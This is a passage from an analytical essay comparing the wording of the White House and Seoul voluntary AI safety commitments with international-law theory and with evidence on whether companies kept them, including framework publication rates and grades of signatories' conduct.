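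That reply was fair in 2001, but it is weaker now because Toope has since developed an alternative with Jutta Brunnée. In *Interactional international law*, Brunnée and Toope (2011) argue that legal obligation has three sources. People need a shared understanding that a norm is necessary. The norm must meet eight criteria from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, which include being public, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably constant. People must also keep up a practice of acting and arguing in line with the norm. Obligation in this sense is an "internalized commitment" rather than a duty imposed from outside and backed by sanctions.

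On this account, a norm's form does not make it law, so calling an AI pledge "voluntary" does not settle how far it binds. The pledges would still do poorly on some of Fuller's criteria. They are public but often unclear, and under the Seoul text each company can revise its approach. Fuller's last criterion is that officials act consistently with the rules, and the White House's request that two companies hold models back from British testers fits badly with a text that encourages outside evaluation.

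A company may well keep a pledge for reasons the scores don't record. Its researchers might resign if it broke its word, or it might not want to be the only leading developer that had dropped a promise. The Anthropic employees who reportedly told people that the company's pause policy was binding seem to have felt this kind of obligation. Yet Anthropic was free to revise the policy, and it did so. Finnemore and Toope can explain why so many people felt bound by the promise, but a coder who read only the text would have had a better idea of how easily the company could change it.

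Researchers could study felt obligation separately, for instance by asking employees in confidence what they think the pledge obliges their company to do. They would have to keep felt obligation distinct from compliance, as they do with legalization. This is harder with the practice of legality that Brunnée and Toope describe, because evidence of that practice comes partly from conduct.

### Pledges and contracts

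Raustiala (2005) raises a different objection in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, arguing that an agreement's legality, structure and substance should be kept apart so that researchers can study how each affects the others. Legality is whether the agreement is legally binding, structure is what it provides for monitoring and dealing with violations, and substance is how much it demands. Raustiala calls legally binding agreements contracts and all others pledges, and argues that the two differ in kind, so legality does not come in degrees as structure and substance do. Raustiala borrows David Hume's remark that "half rights and obligations" are absurdities in law, however natural they seem in everyday life.

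Governments sometimes behave as though it matters whether a commitment is legally binding. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on cuts to their nuclear arsenals that both presidents had already announced, and the White House emphasized that the new version was "legally-binding". But Raustiala cites the legal scholar Steven Ratner's suggestion that many officials are unaware of the distinction between hard and soft law and often don't care about it.

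It can also be hard to tell whether an agreement is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that exchanges of diplomatic letters amounted to a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain. The difficulty of classifying such agreements does not show that there is a middle ground between binding and non-binding. Guzman and Meyer report in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not agreed on whether "soft law" is a coherent category.

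Scoring legal status separately from wording strength answers most of this objection. Both AI pledges have the same legal status, and firmer wording cannot raise it. The label "low" is slightly misleading, though, because on Raustiala's view the pledges carry no legal obligation. Counting wording strength as part of obligation is also risky, because a reader could take a 3 for wording to mean that a company is strongly bound.

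The separation also helps with binding texts. A treaty is still a treaty even if it only requires governments to "seek" or "endeavor" to do something. Raustiala similarly points out that nobody calls constitutional rules soft law just because courts are unlikely to enforce them.

Raustiala leaves precision out because precise rules are not better in themselves, and because how much precision matters depends on whether an institution will later fill in the details of vague ones. The AI pledges create no such institution, so the second reason supports scoring precision here.

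Structure is broader than delegation. A duty to report publicly on one's own compliance would arguably count as structure, but it scores 0 for delegation. Structure can also be strong without state help. Raustiala mentions Lisa Bernstein's study of the diamond industry, which has rejected state law in favour of its own rules, institutions and sanctions. An AI industry body that could expel members for breaking a pledge would make the pledge much harder to ignore without changing its legal status.

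The scores do not measure substance, so they cannot show whether companies accepted firmer or clearer wording in exchange for being asked to do less. Substance would be hard to score because a coder would need to know what each company would have done without the pledge. Raustiala calls the equivalent task for states "enormously, even paralyzingly complicated". He expects powerful states to shape agreements to their liking, so that weaker ones have to change more. Something similar may have happened with the White House text, since the companies that joined in September 2023 took on commitments the White House had first agreed with seven others, most of them leading developers.

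### Another grading of the same pledges

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades the White House and Seoul commitments on dimensions drawn from political theory. It groups them with the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as one case, and compares that case with five others, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. Each dimension is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing.

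| Dimension | What it asks | Rating of the voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Must companies disclose and justify their conduct, and face consequences? | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions? | Failing |
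| Subsidiarity | Is authority held at the right level? | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Is there a backup if one part fails? | Failing |

This is the worst result of the six cases. Rost observes that the companies write the standards, assess themselves against them and interpret the results, and the precision and delegation scores suggest the same. But this agreement is weak confirmation, because each set of ratings comes from a single coder reading the same texts. Rost acknowledges that he rated the cases alone, calls independent raters the most important next step, and publishes the indicators for every rating so that others can dispute them. He also admits that a reviewer could reasonably lower corrigibility to failing, and that subsidiarity may not apply to private arrangements.

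Unlike the legalization scores, his grades apply to the whole system of voluntary commitments, so they can't distinguish the promise to run a bug bounty from the promise to advance privacy, or the White House text from the Seoul text. He also bases them partly on conduct, including Anthropic's 2025 revision of its safety policy and OpenAI's decision to dissolve a safety team in 2024, so they could not be used to test whether the wording of a pledge predicts what companies do.

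A reform would also score differently under the two methods. If a new version of the Seoul text appointed an auditor to publish findings about each company but gave the auditor no power to impose consequences, the delegation score would rise from 0 to 2. Under Rost's indicators, accountability requires information, debate and consequences, so the new text would probably still fail. The delegation score is better for tracking gradual improvements in drafting, while Rost's rating makes it harder to mistake those improvements for a solution.

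Finnemore and Toope thought the legalization framework neglected legitimacy. Rost's framework includes it, but he means something different by the term. He fails the commitments on legitimacy because officials and executives negotiated the White House text without public deliberation or a legislative vote. Finnemore and Toope would expect the executives' part in the negotiations to make their companies feel more bound by the pledge, so the same process could have made it more legitimate to the companies while making it less legitimate to the public.

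## Whether companies keep the higher-scoring promises better

The scores describe only the texts, so they don't show whether companies keep clear promises more often than vague ones. Two texts with 26 signatories between them are too small a sample to show much. The best evidence on how wording affects compliance with a non-binding text comes from a UN document about human rights agencies.

### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

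Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied the Paris Principles, a nonbinding text that a UN workshop wrote in 1991 and the General Assembly endorsed in 1993. The Principles call on every country to set up a national human rights institution, an independent public body that protects human rights and often investigates complaints, and describe how to design one. The study lists 22 safeguards that can make such a body effective, such as the power to open its own investigations, and records which of them the institutions of 107 countries had when they were founded.

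Of the 22 safeguards, eight appear in the Principles in firm language, which Linos and Pegram define as precise, mandatory and unconditional. Nine appear in flexible language, which is vague, optional or conditional. The other five are missing, although experts consider most of them important. The firm provisions mostly use "shall" and the flexible ones "may". When another scholar sorted the safeguards again, only one changed category.

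An ordinary agreement could not show whether this difference in wording matters, because negotiators tend to soften the provisions that their governments will find hard to carry out. If governments then keep the firm promises and neglect the flexible ones, they may do so only because the firm promises were easier to keep.

The Paris workshop gave governments almost no chance to do this. It lasted three days, and few of the fifty participants represented governments. Four participants, from the Australian, French, Mexican and Philippine institutions, wrote the text behind the scenes, and the workshop adopted it on the last day without debate. Some of the wording was close to accidental. The drafters omitted several safeguards typical of Latin American ombudsmen, or put them in flexible language, largely because few of those ombudsmen attended and the other participants knew little about them.

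Linos and Pegram also checked whether the firmly worded safeguards were the easier ones. Institutions that existed before the workshop had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64% of those that received flexible wording. Experts rated the difficulty of the two groups at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

The next table gives the estimated probability that an institution founded after the workshop had a given safeguard:

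| Countries | Safeguard omitted from the Principles | Safeguard in firm language |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Democracies | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Authoritarian states | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Countries were no more likely to adopt a safeguard that the Principles worded flexibly, with terms such as "may", than one that the Principles omitted. This was true of both democracies and authoritarian states.

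A comparison of institutions founded before and after the workshop suggests that flexible wording can backfire. Among authoritarian states, the probability of having a firmly worded safeguard rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while the probability for a flexibly worded one fell from 0.64 to 0.44. In democracies, the probability for flexibly worded safeguards hardly changed. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for meeting an international standard but feared a strong monitor, so they adopted the safeguards that critics could easily check and cut back on the others. They treat this result as more tentative because the two groups of institutions belong to different countries. The result also rests on only 30 authoritarian states.

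Chile shows how a government can use flexible wording. While Chile was designing the national human rights institution it created in 2009, human rights advocates wanted it to hear complaints from individuals, as similar bodies elsewhere in Latin America did. A government minister, Antonio Viera-Gallo, answered that this power was not indispensable under the Paris Principles, and the institution did not get it. Without the Principles, Chile would probably have followed the regional model.

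### From governments to AI companies

The Paris study cannot separate the effect of strong wording from that of precision, because a safeguard had to have both to count as firm. The AI pledges mostly use strong verbs but are not fully precise, so Linos and Pegram might well have classed many of the provisions as flexible. If their result holds for companies, the word "will" adds little to a promise as vague as Seoul paragraph V, on continual investment.

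The study's finding may not fully hold for AI companies. It measured what governments wrote into an institution's founding rules, which outsiders can usually read, whereas companies test models and guard their weights in private. Governments also had an incentive, because a network of human rights institutions gave an "A" grade to members with all the firmly worded safeguards, and a good grade brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies. Campaigners and academics grade AI companies, but neither pledge attaches any benefit to a good grade.

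The companies also had more say over their text than most governments had over the Paris Principles. Linos and Pegram expect firm wording to work at least as well when those who must comply helped write it. They are less sure that flexible wording would still fail, because people may feel more bound by a text they helped negotiate. Their finding that flexible wording fails is therefore less certain to apply to the White House commitments than their finding that firm wording works.

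### Binding verbs and dates at the G7 and G20

Summit promises are a less careful test but a much larger one, thanks to the Toronto research groups' assessments of compliance. Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, analysed 5,994 of these assessments for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20. Members had fully met 62% of the assessed G7 commitments and 54% of the G20 ones. For the G20, four features of the text were associated with compliance:

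| Feature of a G20 commitment | Reported effect on compliance |
|---|---|
| More binding language | +37% |
| A timeframe of several years | −37% |
| A specific date | −40% |
| A sum of money | −55% |

These percentages are probably changes in the odds of compliance. In the same model, the effect for commitments on macroeconomic policy is +110%, which would raise a 54% chance above 100% if it applied to the probability. If the percentages are changes in odds, more binding language would raise a typical G20 commitment's chance of compliance from 54% to about 62%, and a specific date would lower it to about 41%.

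The first result supports the idea that strong verbs help, and Rapson and Kirton consider binding language one of the more plausible causes of compliance, suggesting that it gives members a shared sense of urgency. But their chart for the G7 shows no effect from binding language. G20 leaders also choose their own verbs, so they may use the strongest ones for promises that members already meant to keep.

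The results for dates and money may reflect how demanding such promises are and how they are graded, rather than a harmful effect of precision. Spending a stated sum by a stated year usually takes more than supporting a goal, and graders can more easily fail a government that misses a date than one that supported a goal half-heartedly. Removing the date would then raise the measured compliance rate without changing what anyone did.

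Wording also seems to account for little of the variation in compliance, since all the features in the models, including the state of the economy and the timing of ministerial meetings, together explain only 7.3% of it in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20.

### Grades for the White House signatories

Only Wang and colleagues have graded AI companies' conduct in enough detail to compare it with the text of each commitment. They graded the sixteen White House signatories on what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, so the grades don't cover anything later. The table shows each commitment's average grade beside its precision score.

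| White House commitment | Precision | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Marking AI content | 2 | 92% |
| 6. Public reports | 2 | 64% |
| 7. Societal risks | 0 | 55% |
| 2. Information sharing | 2 | 53% |
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 | 35% |
| 8. Society's challenges | 0 | 35% |
| 4. Outside reporting | 2 | 34% |
| 3. Model weights | 2 | 23% |

The commitment on model weights has the lowest average score, but the paper gives that average as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points for this commitment, while the detailed table gives it all three. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (23%) if Palantir's are counted, and 8 (17%) if they are not.

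Precision does not predict these grades. The two commitments with the highest average grades and the two with the lowest all score 2 for precision. The rank correlation between precision and average grade is 0.02, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With only eight commitments, it would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The figure is also easy to move:

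| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Precision scores and grades as above | 0.02 |
| Commitment 3 scored 1 for precision | 0.28 |
| Full marks on commitment 4 for any one kind of reward | 0.23 |
| Both of these changes | 0.49 |
| Commitment 3 left out | 0.23 |
| Commitments 3 and 5 left out | 0.02 |

Each change is defensible, but a coder who had already seen the grades could choose the changes that produce a respectable correlation. Even a correlation of 0.49 could easily arise by chance.

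Some of the grades do not measure whether a company kept its promise. Half of the companies pass the watermarking indicators automatically because they do not develop models that produce audio or images. The other eight average about 84%, still the highest figure for any commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets content-labelling standards, so the commitment suited work they had a stake in.

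Scoring the security of model weights has the opposite problem, because Wang and colleagues gave a point only for public evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. The companies also never promised to publish their security practices. The method best suits the public reporting commitment, because it is the only White House commitment that requires publication.

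The graders were also generous with vague promises. A stricter team could have given far fewer points for "advancing privacy" without contradicting the text. But the graders gave only Google and Inflection the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and they gave no company the point for helping citizens understand AI.

A real advantage for precise commitments could be hidden by company secrecy, which lowers the grade for a fairly precise commitment, and by generous grading of a vague one. The automatic passes on watermarking could instead make precision seem to help when it doesn't. Nobody can correct for all this without seeing what the companies did in private.

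The grades are even less useful for testing wording strength, because only commitment 7 scores below 3. Its average grade is 55%, slightly higher than the 48% average for the other seven.

Differences between companies are easier to see. OpenAI earned 83% of the points and Apple 13% for the same eight commitments, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. If the wording of the scope rule had determined how companies behaved, the September group might have done better, because its rule covered models that the July rule left out. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

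### The Seoul publication deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit is the most exact in either pledge. It names a document, requires the company to publish it and sets a deadline, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives as the summit of 10–11 February 2025. If the promise had its own row in the table of scores, it would get 3 for wording and at least 2 for precision. Its main ambiguity is what counts as a safety framework "focused on severe risks".

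Most of the companies did not fully keep it on time. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a tracker in which The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the original sixteen signatories after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that had not fully met them. The Midas Project judged the content of the frameworks as well as their existence, so a company could publish on time and still be rated as having only partly met the commitments.

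By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, so six of the original group still had no framework. The tracker had also put six companies in its lowest group ten months earlier. If these were the same six, no company that had clearly missed the deadline published a framework later that year.

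Two of the eight missing companies, IBM and Samsung, are arguable cases. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published documents, notes that IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and that Samsung had published a safety framework for AI on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Counting both would bring the total to fourteen. The other six were Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

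The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, included seven of the Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still did not, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

Mistral objected to the index, telling Axios that its method penalizes companies that release their model weights, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about the overall grade, but the Seoul text makes no exception for such companies. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could meet that requirement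 with a document the public never sees and still not keep its Seoul promise.

### The vaguer Seoul duties

The publication promise was easy to check because it was exact, and the compliance rate was about 60%. The contents of the twelve published frameworks allow a comparison with the vaguer Seoul duties. METR recorded which frameworks include certain elements, several of which roughly match a Seoul paragraph.

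| Seoul duty | Precision | Element in the framework | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks | 1 | When and how often to evaluate models | 9 |
| II: set thresholds | 2 | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| III: explain mitigations | 1 | Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| IV, second duty: not to develop or deploy | 1 | Conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |
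| VI: internal accountability | 1 | Oversight of how the company follows its policy | 12 |

Every framework covers the vague duties of safeguards and accountability, but only nine set the capability thresholds that the more precise paragraph II calls for. Almost any passage about oversight counts as an accountability measure, while a company either has a capability threshold or does not, so the difference does not mean that vagueness improves conduct.

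The frameworks look weaker when judged on quality. Stelling and colleagues compared the same twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, though most had set some kind of threshold. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul signatories' duty to explain changes publicly.

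These results resemble what Linos and Pegram found in authoritarian states, where governments adopted the safeguards that outsiders could check and neglected the rest. Companies may likewise have focused on producing a document without giving it much substance. This is only a possibility, because nobody knows what the frameworks would have contained if the Seoul text had set no deadline.

Companies did worst on the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, which was one of the main points of the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six of the twenty signatories had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

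The number may have fallen since. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first four of those companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute did not grade Microsoft or G42. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about its letter grades, but anyone can check Anthropic's change by comparing versions of its policy.

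### Promises that companies would have kept anyway

Even a strong link between precise wording and good conduct would not prove that the wording caused the conduct. Linos and Pegram cite a 1996 argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states choose their own commitments and may promise only what they already planned to do. States can then comply almost perfectly with an agreement that does not change what they do.

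AI companies can also promise to do what they already do. Suppose that eight of ten companies already pay outsiders to report flaws, and all ten then make a firm, clear promise to do so. If none of them changes its behavior, the promise has a compliance rate of 80% and no effect. Suppose the same ten companies also make a vague promise to do something expensive, and three of them do it only because they promised. That promise has a compliance rate of only 30%, but it has a larger effect.

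Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to do anything new to meet the Seoul deadline. Anthropic had a framework by September 2023 and OpenAI had one by December, months before they promised to publish one. They still had to keep their frameworks in line with the commitments.

For other companies the deadline may have mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. This cluster in the year of the deadline is consistent with the promise having had an effect, but also with companies preparing for regulation, since the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's SB 53 is now in force too, so a framework that appears today is even weaker evidence that the Seoul promise worked.

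Comparing signatories with non-signatories would help, but the available sample is too small. In the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven signatories have a framework, while the non-signatories DeepSeek and Alibaba have none. But both are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that three of the signatories that had not published a framework by late 2025 are Chinese too. The pattern could reflect where a company is based as easily as whether it signed.

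The promise not to develop or deploy scores lower for wording and precision than the promise to publish a framework, and companies have kept less of it in their own policies. This fits the view that firm, exact wording helps, but the promise not to develop or deploy is also much harder to keep. Companies would have had reason to soften it when they agreed to it and to retreat from it later, whatever verb it used. To separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty, researchers would need some companies to make a firm version of the same demanding promise and others a flexible version, with something other than the companies' own preferences deciding which version each made.
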